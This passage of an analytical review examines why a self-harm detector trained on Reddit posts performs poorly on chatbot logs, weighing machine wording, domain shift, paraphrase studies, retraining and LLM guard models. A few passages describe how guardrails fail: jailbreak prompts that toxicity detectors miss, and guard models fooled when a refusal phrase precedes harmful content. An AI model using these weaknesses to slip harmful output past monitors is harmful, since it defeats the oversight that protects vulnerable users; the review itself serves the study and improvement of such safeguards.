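To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h mislabels a target text, either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target texts. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on source texts. On source texts they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

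Making the two domains look more alike reduces only the divergence. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this may not be enough when no single classifier has a low error on both domains. An engineer could rewrite every Reddit post in a chatbot's style and still get poor results if the forum labels and the annotators' labels meant different things.

The bound is probably too loose to be useful for IBM's detector. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a simpler version of the divergence by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts, and the divergence is greater when the two are easier to tell apart. Forum posts and workplace logs must be very easy to tell apart, which would put ½d close to 1 and the bound on the error near or above 100%.

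A tighter limit would still not show whether to expect false flags or misses, because the target error adds them together. It equals p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f, and with p at 0.445%, misses can contribute at most 0.445%. On the logs, misses contribute 0.29% and false flags 0.37%, for a total of 0.66%. Suppose the theory guaranteed at most 89 errors in the 20,000 log items, which contain 89 real cases. A detector that flagged nothing would meet that limit, and so would one that caught every real case but also raised 89 false flags, for a precision of 50%.

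Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they checked their annotators' work. Nearly all texts were harmless, so agreement between annotators and auditors could look arbitrarily high. For each category, they audited ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%, and computed an F1 score from those instead.

If we apply the bound to real cases alone, the error is the miss rate. λ is zero if the family includes a classifier that flags everything, because that classifier misses nothing. The miss rate in production can then exceed the 3.97% on the Reddit test by at most ½d, where d is the divergence between real cases on the forums and real cases in production. But estimating d requires a sample of real cases from production, and an operator who has one can simply run the detector on it and count the misses.

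## Rewriting experiments: the same content in machine words

If machine authorship caused the detector's poor recall on the IBM logs, the detector should also do worse on forum posts that a machine has reworded. Rewording should leave the topic, the label and the prevalence unchanged, so any new errors should come from the wording. This design comes closest to isolating authorship, but it fails if the machine changes the content as well as the style.

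### IBM's paraphrased test posts

Zhang and Ren paraphrased the Reddit test posts with a tool based on T5, a language model that Google released in 2019. They ran the original detector on the paraphrases and scored its answers against the original labels. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| | Original posts | Paraphrased posts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.03% | 69.85% |
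| False positive rate | 1.77% | 1.87% |
| Precision | 98.13% | 97.31% |
| Accuracy | 97.15% | 84.23% |
| Missed, out of 1,967 real cases | 78 | 593 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of 2,033 harmless posts | 36 | 38 |

Misses rose more than sevenfold, while false flags rose by two. Zhang and Ren write that both kinds of error "increased significantly", but this is true only of the misses. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that machine wording makes the detector miss real cases, but not their abstract's complaint about false refusals. Even precision would fall only a little, from 19.5% to about 14% at the prevalence in the logs.

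Recall fell by 26 points on the paraphrases and by 60 points on the logs. This does not show that machine authorship explains 26 of the 60 points, because some log items are prompts that people wrote, and T5 did not write the responses. The paraphrases also differ from the original posts in more than wording.

### What the paraphraser changed

Zhang and Ren print two posts with their paraphrases. In one, an angry and lonely man complains that people read his messages and ignore him. The detector flagged the original but missed the paraphrase. T5 had cut the post from about 105 words to 44 by copying three passages word for word, changing their order and dropping the rest, including the sentences in which the man says that he feels alone and wants company.

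The shortened paraphrase is a rant against society that ends with a remark that most of the people the poster texted saw his message. It still contains a hope that "we will all die", but an annotator who saw only this version might not label it as self-harm. The detector's answer counts as a miss because the paraphrase kept the label of the longer post. The style hardly changed, and the paraphrase still contains swearing.

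The other post is by a teenager who worries about revealing their age to an online community. The detector passed the original and flagged the paraphrase, in which the writer has considered "just disappearing". Those words are not in the printed original, so either T5 added them or Zhang and Ren shortened the post for print. If T5 added them, the detector reacted to new content that sounds a little like a suicidal thought.

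Deletion alone could produce the pattern in the table. The detector's pooling layer keeps only the largest values, so a post that loses its most alarming sentence will probably get a lower score. Harmless posts have no such sentence, so recall would fall while the false positive rate stayed the same, even if T5 wrote exactly like a person. Zhang and Ren could have checked this by deleting the same sentences from the original posts and running the detector on what was left.

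They argue that the meaning stayed the same because more than 98% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8. To get this figure, an embedding model turns each text into one vector. For vectors u and v,

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because a single vector represents the whole text, the score can stay high even when a few important sentences are missing.

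Suppose a post has ten sentences, six about a bad week at school and four about wanting to die. For simplicity, assume that the post's vector is the average of its sentence vectors and that the vectors for the two subjects are at right angles. If a paraphraser deletes all four sentences about dying, the similarity between the two versions is 6/√(6² + 4²), or 0.83, which still passes the 0.8 mark. If only one of the ten sentences was about dying, deleting it leaves a similarity of 0.99. The lonely man's post scored 0.91 after losing more than half its words. Some embedding models also give fairly high scores to unrelated texts, and Zhang and Ren do not report the similarity of random pairs for comparison.

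Similarity scores can also miss a change of mood. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, paraphrased true and false claims about COVID-19 and compared each original with its paraphrase using BERTScore, which matches texts word by word instead of as wholes. They also measured how positive or negative each version was. In about 7% of the pairs rewritten by a GPT model, the sentiment moved so far that it had probably flipped, although many of these pairs had high similarity scores. A paraphrase that keeps the events of a post but brightens its mood may no longer contain what justified the post's self-harm label.

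Das and Dodge also compared a small paraphraser with larger models. A BERT detector classified 93.0% of the original claims correctly, 92.2% of the GPT paraphrases, 90.2% of those by Llama, and 87.7% of those by Pegasus, a small model of about the same age as T5. Pegasus also preserved the meaning least well. If T5 behaves like Pegasus, much of IBM's 26-point drop may come from clumsy rewriting that a current LLM would avoid. (On a second dataset, of politicians' statements, no paraphraser was consistently harder on the detectors, but those detectors were right only about a quarter of the time to begin with.)

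### How machine text differs from human text

T5's paraphrases may also understate the effect of style, because a chatbot would not have written anything like the lonely man's 44 words. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured how chatbots write. They took thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and cut two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each. They asked six LLMs to continue the first piece for 500 words in the same style, then compared each continuation with the second human piece on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

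GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often, and some obscenities less than a hundredth as often. The result is dense and formal. In an invented example, a post that begins "i can't sleep and it's all getting worse" might become a sentence about "persistent insomnia and a deterioration in mood". The new sentence keeps the facts but drops the "I" and nearly every word that the forum posts used to train a detector would contain in that setting.

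*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), an analysis of essays before and after revision, found that pronouns fell by 31% to 56% and adjectives rose by 40% to 87% even when LLMs made only minimal edits. People who revised essays themselves usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. People usually disclose distress in the first person, so a detector may depend heavily on the pronouns that LLMs seem to remove.

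People who revised essays themselves usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. People usually disclose distress in the first person, so a detector may depend heavily on the first-person words that LLMs remove.

Much of this style comes from instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 models before and after that training, and the raw versions were much closer to human writing. Larger models were no closer than smaller ones. T5 paraphrasers do not go through instruction tuning, which is another reason to doubt that they can stand in for chatbots.

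The style also varies between models. *llm style*, Alex Reinhart's annotated reading list, includes a 2026 study by Mansfield and colleagues in which GPT-4o expressed more approval and admiration than human academic writers, while GPT-5's emotional expression was flattened. Zhang and Ren's claim that machine text lacks emotional cues therefore fits GPT-5 better than GPT-4o. In another study on the list, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned LLMs on tweets, which greatly reduced the differences between the models' tweets and human ones. A detector that performs poorly on text from a standard assistant might do better on text from a companion chatbot tuned to sound like a friend.

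### Tight clusters and scattered human texts

Machine texts also tend to resemble one another. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, which Zhang and Ren cite for their first hypothesis, found that sentence lengths varied less in the output of six LLMs than in human news. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared whole texts by cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The average distance was 0.30 between two LLM texts and 0.47 between two human texts. On a collection that included texts altered to fool detectors of machine writing, the figures were 0.19 and 0.87. The encoder that produced their text vectors was trained to pull similar texts together and push others apart, which probably exaggerates the contrast.

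A self-harm detector draws a boundary between two sets of scattered human posts, and a few posts from each set fall on the wrong side. If an LLM's texts about self-harm all lie close together, most of them will be on the same side of that boundary. The detector would then catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them, and it would be hard to predict which from its recall on human posts. Switching to another LLM could reverse the result, since texts from different models seem to form different clusters. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six LLMs fell into six separate groups, some wider than others.

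Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on a self-harm detector. It may be too strong, because the clusters reflect style and a good detector should respond mainly to content. Recall on IBM's paraphrases was 70%, not all or nothing, but T5 copied so much human wording that its output may not have formed a cluster.

### Rewrites by larger models

The most thorough test of classifiers on LLM rewrites is in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained classifiers to predict people's age, politics, personality and other traits from their original texts, then applied the same classifiers to versions polished by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro. The meaning seems to have survived better than in IBM's test, since 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95, although the two studies may have used different embedding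 models.

The F1 scores fell by about six points on average, a substantial drop given that the classifiers were not much better than chance to begin with. The last column below shows how much of their advantage over random guessing they lost.

| Trait | F1 by chance | F1 on originals | F1 on rewrites | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
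| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

The new errors mostly went in consistent directions. After rewriting, the classifiers overestimated authors' ages, labeled too many as male and too many as Democrats, and usually underestimated their empathy. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports a similar shift in classifiers that guess an author's native language from a research abstract. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, recall for British English fell as low as 11%, while recall for American English rose. In IBM's experiment, rewriting likewise moved hundreds of texts from the self-harm class to the harmless class and almost none the other way.

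These studies make it more plausible that machine wording can mislead a self-harm detector, but they do not show by how much. Polishing can easily remove the faint traces that age leaves in a person's writing, but a faithful rewrite has to keep a statement that someone wants to die, because that is part of the content. Sourati and colleagues warn that suicidal thoughts could become harder to detect, but they did not test any mental-health trait.

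Faithful rewrites are also hard to get, even from newer models. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset of indirect language about self-harm, used LLMs to adapt texts to settings such as a chat with a counsellor, with instructions to preserve the risk. Two of the dataset's authors checked 270 of the rewrites between them. They rated the quality above 4 out of 5 on average, but found that about 10% did not preserve the severity. A test that kept the old labels on such rewrites would count some of the rewriter's mistakes as the detector's.

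Each rewrite needs a new label, because paraphrasing can change the content as well as the wording. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) does this for sensitive language in general, using experts' ratings of sentences before and after an LLM paraphrased them. A change in the classifier's answer can be attributed to wording only if the experts' rating stays the same; if their rating changes, the paraphrase has changed the content. No published study appears to have done the same for self-harm posts, using a current LLM to rewrite them and running a detector on both versions.

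### Detectors that over-flag machine text

Rewriting can also cause false flags. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on celebrity news that included genuine stories by people and fake stories by both people and ChatGPT. The detectors recognised at least 98% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased genuine stories, the detectors wrongly flagged 42% to 76% of the paraphrases, compared with 7% to 20% of genuine stories in human wording.

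The cause was almost certainly the training data. Every machine-written story in it was fake, so a detector could learn to treat machine style as a sign of fake news. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased genuine stories to the training set, the detectors classified 89% to 95% of these correctly. Their detection of human-written fakes also improved by 6 to 13 points, perhaps because they could no longer rely on machine style.

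IBM's detector had no chance to learn this shortcut, because its training posts contained very little machine text in either class. It seems to respond to signs of distress instead, which may be why rewriting caused misses with IBM's detector and false flags in Su and colleagues' experiment. Adding machine text to only one class of a training set could therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

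Later work shows no consistent direction of error. Das and Dodge found that paraphrasing COVID-19 claims lowered precision and recall about equally. *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate-speech detectors on LLM output, found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and describes one that OpenAI's moderation model wrongly flagged. Profanity was rare in GPT-4o's continuations of ordinary texts, so the amount of profanity in machine text depends on what people ask the model to write. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which repeated the test, found that detectors did much worse on human samples than on machine ones. However, the human samples came from a separate dataset, so the gap may be due to their subject matter or labels.

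A classifier can learn to use a stock phrase as a shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that, in the training data of guard models that classify LLM responses, refusal phrases appeared almost exclusively in responses labelled harmless. A model trained on such data can treat the phrase as evidence of safety even when harmful content follows it. A self-harm detector trained on chatbot responses could make the same mistake with a helpline number if the number appeared only in its harmless examples.

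## Tests on other data: changing the domain, the author or both

IBM's paraphrase test changed the wording of forum posts while trying to keep their content. Other researchers have instead tested classifiers on new kinds of human-written text. If detectors miss most real cases there too, IBM's results can be explained without machine authorship.

### From one platform to another

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers to detect depression in users of one social media platform and tested them on users of another. They found that performance dropped substantially and that confounding factors can make a classifier look better than it is.

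Like IBM, they studied proxy labels, which stand in for a clinician's judgement. A common one is a user's statement that a doctor has diagnosed them with depression. In *Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022), two of the same researchers found personality-related biases in datasets built this way. A classifier trained on such data may learn to recognise the kind of person who announces a diagnosis. They recommend choosing a comparison group that resembles the positive group in other respects. IBM did not match its two forums in this way.

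In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four models on 35,556 posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, then tested them on other posts from the same collection, on Reddit comments and on tweets. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a random text from a class gets a higher score for that class than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. BERT's average AUC over the four classes was 0.984 on the original collection, 0.645 on Reddit and 0.596 on Twitter, so it lost 70% of its advantage over guessing on Reddit and 80% on Twitter.

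Accuracy on Reddit was between 75% and 79%, which sounds respectable. But Pall and Yadav give a macro F1 (the average of the four classes' F1 scores) of 0.224 for a model that calls every comment normal, which implies that about 81% of the comments were normal. That model would have been more accurate than any of theirs. (Their equivalent figure for Twitter, 0.266, must be a mistake, because a model that only ever predicts one of four classes cannot score above 0.25.)

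The test data differed from the training data in labels and length as well as platform. The Reddit comments and tweets had labels for emotions, not mental health, so Pall and Yadav counted sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. An angry comment about a referee would therefore count as stress. The training posts averaged 118 words, compared with 14 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets. The training collection already included posts from several social media platforms.

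One of the four models had been trained on the same collection of Reddit comments used in the test. Its AUC on them was only 0.703, so familiarity with their style helped very little. A change in what the labels meant probably caused much of the drop in performance. Further training on a few hundred labelled texts from each platform raised the AUC by 0.216 on average, but the models could have learned the new labels as well as the new style from those texts.

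### Social media detectors on chatbot prompts

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a test closer to IBM's situation, though it covers toxic language instead of self-harm. It uses 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in spring 2023. About 7.1% were toxic. People mostly state their views on social media, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic prompt can look like a polite request.

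The researchers tried several existing detectors on the prompts. They also trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, separately on each of several datasets.

| Detector | Training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Mainly social media, plus some production text | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| Perspective API | Online comments | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | Tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% |
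| RoBERTa | Tweets | 22.6% | 15.9% |
| RoBERTa | Online comments | 57.1% | 19.0% |
| RoBERTa | Sentences from web pages | 36.9% | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa | Conversations with older chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% |
| RoBERTa | Statements written by GPT-3 | 20.4% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa | ToxicChat's own training half | 75.9% | 68.7% |

The first three detectors made few false flags but missed most of the toxic prompts. IBM's detector also missed most real cases on the logs, and here people had written the prompts. A change of domain can therefore cause very low recall without any machine text. (The researchers also tested a detector called HateBERT, but its printed precision of 6.3% is too low to be consistent with its recall of 77.3% if they scored it on the hand-labelled prompts, as they describe.)

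Jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text, could be part of the problem. The researchers counted them as toxic even when the wording was harmless. They make up about a quarter of the toxic prompts, and social media datasets contain nothing like them. But OpenAI's service caught 10.5% of the jailbreaks and 11.7% of all toxic prompts, so it must have done almost as badly on the ordinary toxic prompts.

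The threshold explains more of the failure. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught almost nothing at its recommended threshold of 0.7. In a trial on 720 prompts, a threshold of about 0.04 would have missed only one of 48 toxic prompts. It would also have flagged about 40% of all prompts, and only roughly one flag in six would have been right. That is far too many false flags for automatic blocking, but toxic prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones. The classifier therefore kept some ability to tell them apart, although its scores had become much too low for the recommended threshold. IBM's detector may have had the same problem.

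Toxicity labels also depend partly on how toxicity is defined. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran three versions of Llama Guard, a family of LLM-based guardrail classifiers, on a later release of ToxicChat. These classifiers are meant for chatbot conversations, yet they missed between 50% and 63% of the toxic prompts. Training on chatbot text evidently isn't enough if the labels follow a different definition. RoBERTa had much better recall after training on ToxicChat's own prompts, and much of that improvement may come from learning what the four annotators meant by toxic.

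In the GPT-3 row, the training text came from a machine and the test text from people, the reverse of IBM's situation. Recall was fairly high, but four out of five flags were wrong. This comparison doesn't establish that moving from machine text to human text causes false flags and moving the other way causes misses, because the subject changed too. The GPT-3 statements were about hate towards particular groups, which is narrower than toxicity in general. RoBERTa also made many false flags when its training text came from human web pages.

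Lin and colleagues also trained and tested a version of RoBERTa on Vicuna's responses alone. Precision fell from 75.9% to 68.6% and recall from 68.7% to 58.7%. The labels still described the prompts, so when Vicuna declined a toxic request, its harmless reply counted as toxic. These results therefore aren't a comparison of human and machine authors.

### False flags after filtering

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) changed both the domain and the author. They used Perspective API, a classifier for human-written comments, to score text from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They then made the model less toxic and asked people whether the high-scoring texts were toxic.

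They used three methods, alone and in combination. The first removed toxic documents from the training data, and its strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. The second filtered the output with a separate BERT classifier. The system generated up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped as soon as one scored below 0.01. The third steered the model away from toxic language as it generated text.

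At least three people rated each text. For the original model, the share of people who found a text toxic rose with its Perspective score, as it should. After the strongest interventions, raters found most of the texts with scores above 0.75 not toxic. Identity terms often caused these high scores. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the flagged outputs from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

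Precision falls mainly because filtering removes true cases. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, of which 500 are toxic, and a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 400 correct flags and 95 false ones, for a precision of 81%. If filtering leaves only 25 toxic texts among the 10,000, the classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, raises 20 correct flags and about 100 false ones, and its precision falls to 17%.

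Filtering can also change which harmless texts remain. An obvious insult would probably get a high score from both BERT and Perspective API, so the BERT filter would remove it. A text that passes the filter but still gets a high score from Perspective API is more likely to be one that Perspective API scored wrongly, such as a harmless sentence that mentions gay people.

This result is better evidence about rarity than about machine authorship. All the rated continuations came from language models, but Perspective API's flags became unreliable only after filtering had made toxic text rare. A raw language model is also an easy case for a classifier trained on human text, since its style is closer to human writing than a chatbot's. Current chatbots resemble the filtered models in that their training discourages harmful responses, so most of a detector's flags could be false even if it handled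 their style perfectly.

Machine generation did cause one error of its own. Earlier tests had cut off each output after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), sometimes in the middle of a word. A word beginning with "ass" could then be shortened to an insult and trigger a flag. A chatbot that checks its responses while streaming them could have the same problem.

Welbl and colleagues also found errors linked to dialect. They had the most strictly trained model continue tweets in African-American English and in English more typical of white Americans. According to Perspective API, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations was 22% for the African-American English tweets and 14% for the others. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity in both groups. They rated only 100 texts per group, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but their average ratings did not support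 the gap in the automatic scores.

### Which LLM wrote the response

If machine style matters, a guardrail's performance might depend on which LLM wrote the text. Liu and colleagues tested this with nine guard models, which are guardrails built from LLMs. Ten LLMs responded to harmful requests, many of them disguised as jailbreaks, and the guard models labeled each response safe or unsafe.

The table gives F1 scores for four of the ten LLMs. The last column gives the lowest and highest calibration error across all ten. Calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. The researchers grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If a guard model's confidence is 95% for a group of answers and its accuracy is 70%, the gap is 25 points.

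| Guard model | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen | Zephyr | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 44.4% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 72.7% | 10.5–49.4 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 71.4% | 72.1% | 88.9% | 78.4% | 5.8–39.4 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 60.0% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 87.7% | 17.1–36.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 31.2% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 89.3% | 22.2–40.8 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 33.3% | 56.3% | 66.7% | 80.8% | 17.4–36.3 |
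| HarmBench-Llama | 70.6% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 6.4–26.7 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0% | 92.3% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 3.0–30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6% | 74.2% | 79.1% | 92.6% | 14.4–26.2 |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 89.9% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 9.2–37.3 |

The differences are large. Aegis-Guard-D scored 89.3% on Zephyr's responses and 31.2% on Llama 2's. Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models do worse on unfamiliar LLMs if they were trained on responses from only one LLM. They point out that the Aegis models learned from responses by Mistral, while WildGuard and the two HarmBench models learned from responses by a wider range of LLMs and were more reliable.

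Some results fit this explanation. Aegis-Guard-D did best on Zephyr, which is a version of Mistral. But MD-Judge and WildGuard also did best on Zephyr, and Llama-Guard did worst on Llama 2 even though its training responses came from Llama models. The HarmBench models also had an advantage, because the test responses came from the validation set their developers had used.

The rarity of harmful responses could account for much of the pattern. Eight of the nine guard models got their lowest F1 score on Llama 2, which probably gave fewer harmful answers than the others because it refused more often. F1 falls as harmful responses become rarer, even if the guard model is no worse at recognising either kind of response. For example, if a guard model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, its expected counts on 60 responses give an F1 score of 90% when half are harmful, but 64% when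 only six are. Separate figures for recall and the false positive rate would have shown whether the style of the responses made a difference.

The samples are also small, at 33 to 69 responses per LLM, so a few difficult responses can change a score a lot. All ten LLMs date from 2023, which makes the figures a poor guide to how guard models handle responses from current LLMs.

Liu and colleagues repeated the calibration test on responses from three commercial models. Calibration error was zero for all nine guard models on GPT-4's responses and close to zero for most of them on Claude 2's. On GPT-3.5's, it ranged from zero to 39.1 points. They explain that the jailbreaks rarely worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose clear refusals were easy to classify. A guard model can therefore look perfectly calibrated on an LLM's responses without having to recognise a harmful one.

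A guard model also takes the user's prompt as input along with the response, so some of the errors on machine-written responses may come from the human-written prompts. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single space, Llama-Guard3 gave this blank response an average probability of 62.9% of being safe if the prompt was harmless, but only 16.4% if the prompt was harmful. The other two Llama Guard models behaved similarly.

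### IBM's detectors on public test sets

Zhang and Ren tested two retrained versions of their self-harm detector on ToxicChat and on a set of prompts OpenAI published with its moderation research. Accuracy was high, but they called precision, recall and F1 "disproportionately low". They blame the test sets, which they think are badly labelled and contain too few self-harm cases to evaluate a specialised detector.

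Zhang and Ren's example of a bad label is the self-harm label on a ToxicChat prompt, which they regard as an annotator's mistake. The user's wife wants to weigh more than 600 pounds, the idea excites them both, and the user asks what to say to encourage her.

The example is strange because their own definition of self-harm content includes eating disorders and text that encourages acts of self-harm. A request for ways to encourage someone to reach a dangerous weight could reasonably count, but an annotator might decide that it does not, since the wife is not trying to hurt herself. The category's boundaries are unclear in cases like this, which is a problem for IBM's labels as well.

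The source of the label is also unclear. Lin and colleagues describe human labels only for toxicity and jailbreaking, not self-harm. They also ran OpenAI's moderation service, which has self-harm categories, on prompts from the dataset. If Zhang and Ren took their labels from its output, then another classifier, not a person, made the mistake they describe.

The rarity of self-harm in OpenAI's set can explain the detectors' high accuracy and low precision, but not their low recall, because chance could as easily have raised recall as lowered it. Self-harm is also very rare in IBM's own logs, where the same two detectors had a recall above 90%. OpenAI's set has 1,680 prompts, so just eight cases of self-harm would make it more common there than in the logs.

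A simpler explanation is that retraining on text from IBM's platform prepared the detectors only for that platform. Toxicity detectors had the same problem with ToxicChat. Different definitions of self-harm could also have lowered recall, as could enough wrong labels. Zhang and Ren could have checked by relabelling the texts marked as self-harm and scoring the detectors again. One doubtful example is not enough to dismiss two test sets, especially when the alternative benchmark comes from the same logs as the new training text.

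### A two-by-two test

None of these studies separates the effects of author and domain, because none tests the same detector on all four combinations of the two. The table shows which combinations each study covers.

| | Narrow domain | Open domain |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | IBM's Reddit test | ToxicChat's prompts, for toxicity |
| Machine author | IBM's paraphrases, some of which lost content | Responses tested by Welbl and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, for toxicity or other harm |

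The IBM logs mix prompts with responses, so they cover both a change of domain alone and a change of domain and author together. InstructLab's questions would test a change of domain alone, but only about eight of them were real cases. Pall and Yadav's study moves from one set of human posts to another, so it doesn't test a change from human to LLM authorship.

A proper test would use one detector, one definition of self-harm and one group of annotators for all four combinations of domain and author. Each combination would have texts of similar length and the same prevalence of self-harm, so that precision and F1 could be compared directly. The machine text should come from several current LLMs, and annotators should label it from scratch.

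Testing all four combinations of author and domain is necessary because the two effects may not add up. In an invented example, recall is 96% on human forum posts, 86% on machine versions of them, 60% on human text about any topic and 36% on machine text about any topic. Changing only the author lowers recall by 10 points and changing only the domain lowers it by 36, but changing both lowers it by 60. The remaining 14 points are lost only when both change, so it would be wrong to assign the whole drop to one cause or divide it neatly between the two.

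The test would have to be fairly large. With 400 real cases in each cell and recall near 50%, each recall figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The extra loss when both change has a margin of about 10 points because it combines the uncertainty of all four cells. Each cell would also need about as many harmless texts as IBM's log benchmark has, or there would be too few false flags to compare.

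The machine-written cases are hard to define. People mostly disclose distress, while a chatbot's harmful responses usually encourage or explain self-harm. If the human-written cases were disclosures and the machine-written cases were instructions, the label's meaning would change along with the author. Researchers could avoid this by using machine text written in a person's voice, such as a message that a user asked an LLM to polish or a story character's words. The result would then apply to machine wording in general, but less directly to typical chatbot responses.

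Collecting human-written cases in an open domain would take the most work. At the prevalence in IBM's benchmark, annotators would have to read about 90,000 random prompts to find 400 real cases. They could save time by reading only the prompts that another detector scored highly, but the test would leave out any cases that detector missed, and the detector under test may miss the same ones.

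## Retraining experiments: adding production text

Retraining on text from the logs cut the IBM detector's misses on the log benchmark from 57 to 6 and its false flags from 74 to 18. Most, and perhaps all, of the added text was harmless. This suggests that a lack of machine-written self-harm examples was not the main reason the detector missed real cases, because adding harmless text should not have helped much if it were.

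### A third label for false flags

Zhang and Ren ran the original detector on the logs and had people sort the flagged texts into real cases and false ones. They removed duplicates from the false ones and checked the rest for diversity and balance, but give no details of these checks. They gave the remaining texts a third label, "neutral", and combined them with the posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers in a new training set.

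The new set had 40,000 texts divided evenly among the three labels, so about 13,300 were neutral. In the benchmark, the original detector raised 74 false flags per 20,000 log items. At that rate, finding 13,300 false flags would take about 3.6 million log items, and people would have to check about 19,000 flags.

According to DeLuca and colleagues, IBM's classifiers output the most probable label. The three-class detector flags a text if that label is "self-harm", and the other two labels count as harmless. With three labels, "self-harm" can be the most probable at only 34%, so the extra label may also work like a lower threshold.

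For comparison, Zhang and Ren trained a two-class detector without the r/teenagers posts. They used about 20,000 positive examples from r/SuicideWatch and about 20,000 negative examples, all of them false flags from the logs.

### Fewer misses and fewer false flags

On the logs, the three-class detector had 82.18% precision and 93.26% recall, and the two-class detector had 75.22% precision and 95.51% recall. The table gives the counts that fit these percentages and those for InstructLab.

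| Text | Original detector | Three-class detector | Two-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM logs | 32 of 89 caught, 74 false flags | 83 of 89 caught, 18 false flags | 85 of 89 caught, 28 false flags |
| InstructLab contexts | 0 of 9 caught, about 52 false flags | 9 of 9 caught, 15 false flags | 9 of 9 caught, 63 false flags |
| InstructLab questions | 1 of 8 caught, 37 false flags | 8 of 8 caught, 19 false flags | 6 of 8 caught, 14 false flags |
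| InstructLab answers | 10 of 16 caught, 69 false flags | 6 of 6 caught, 11 false flags | 6 of 6 caught, 15 false flags |

A reviewer of the logs would open 101 flagged items instead of 106, and 83 of them would be real cases instead of 32. This large improvement depends on how common real cases are in the benchmark. At the 0.05% prevalence that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT messages, the same error rates would give a precision of about 34% for the three-class detector and 25% for the two-class one.

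On the logs, the two retrained detectors differ by only two real cases and ten false flags, which could be chance. The gap is much wider on InstructLab's contexts, where the three-class detector wrongly flagged 0.24% of harmless texts and the two-class detector wrongly flagged 1.02%, more than the original detector's 0.87%.

A likely reason is that all of the two-class detector's negative examples were texts that had fooled the original. Its training data included none of the harmless texts that the original classified correctly, so the two-class detector could misclassify those instead. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which studies a guardrail that its operators keep retraining in production, supports this explanation. In that study, performance suffered when the training data left out the records that were easy for the previous version.

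It is less clear that the third label itself helped, because the two retrained detectors differ both in the number of labels and in whether their training data included r/teenagers posts. Zhang and Ren could have separated the two effects by training a two-class detector whose negatives included both the r/teenagers posts and the false flags, but they report no such test.

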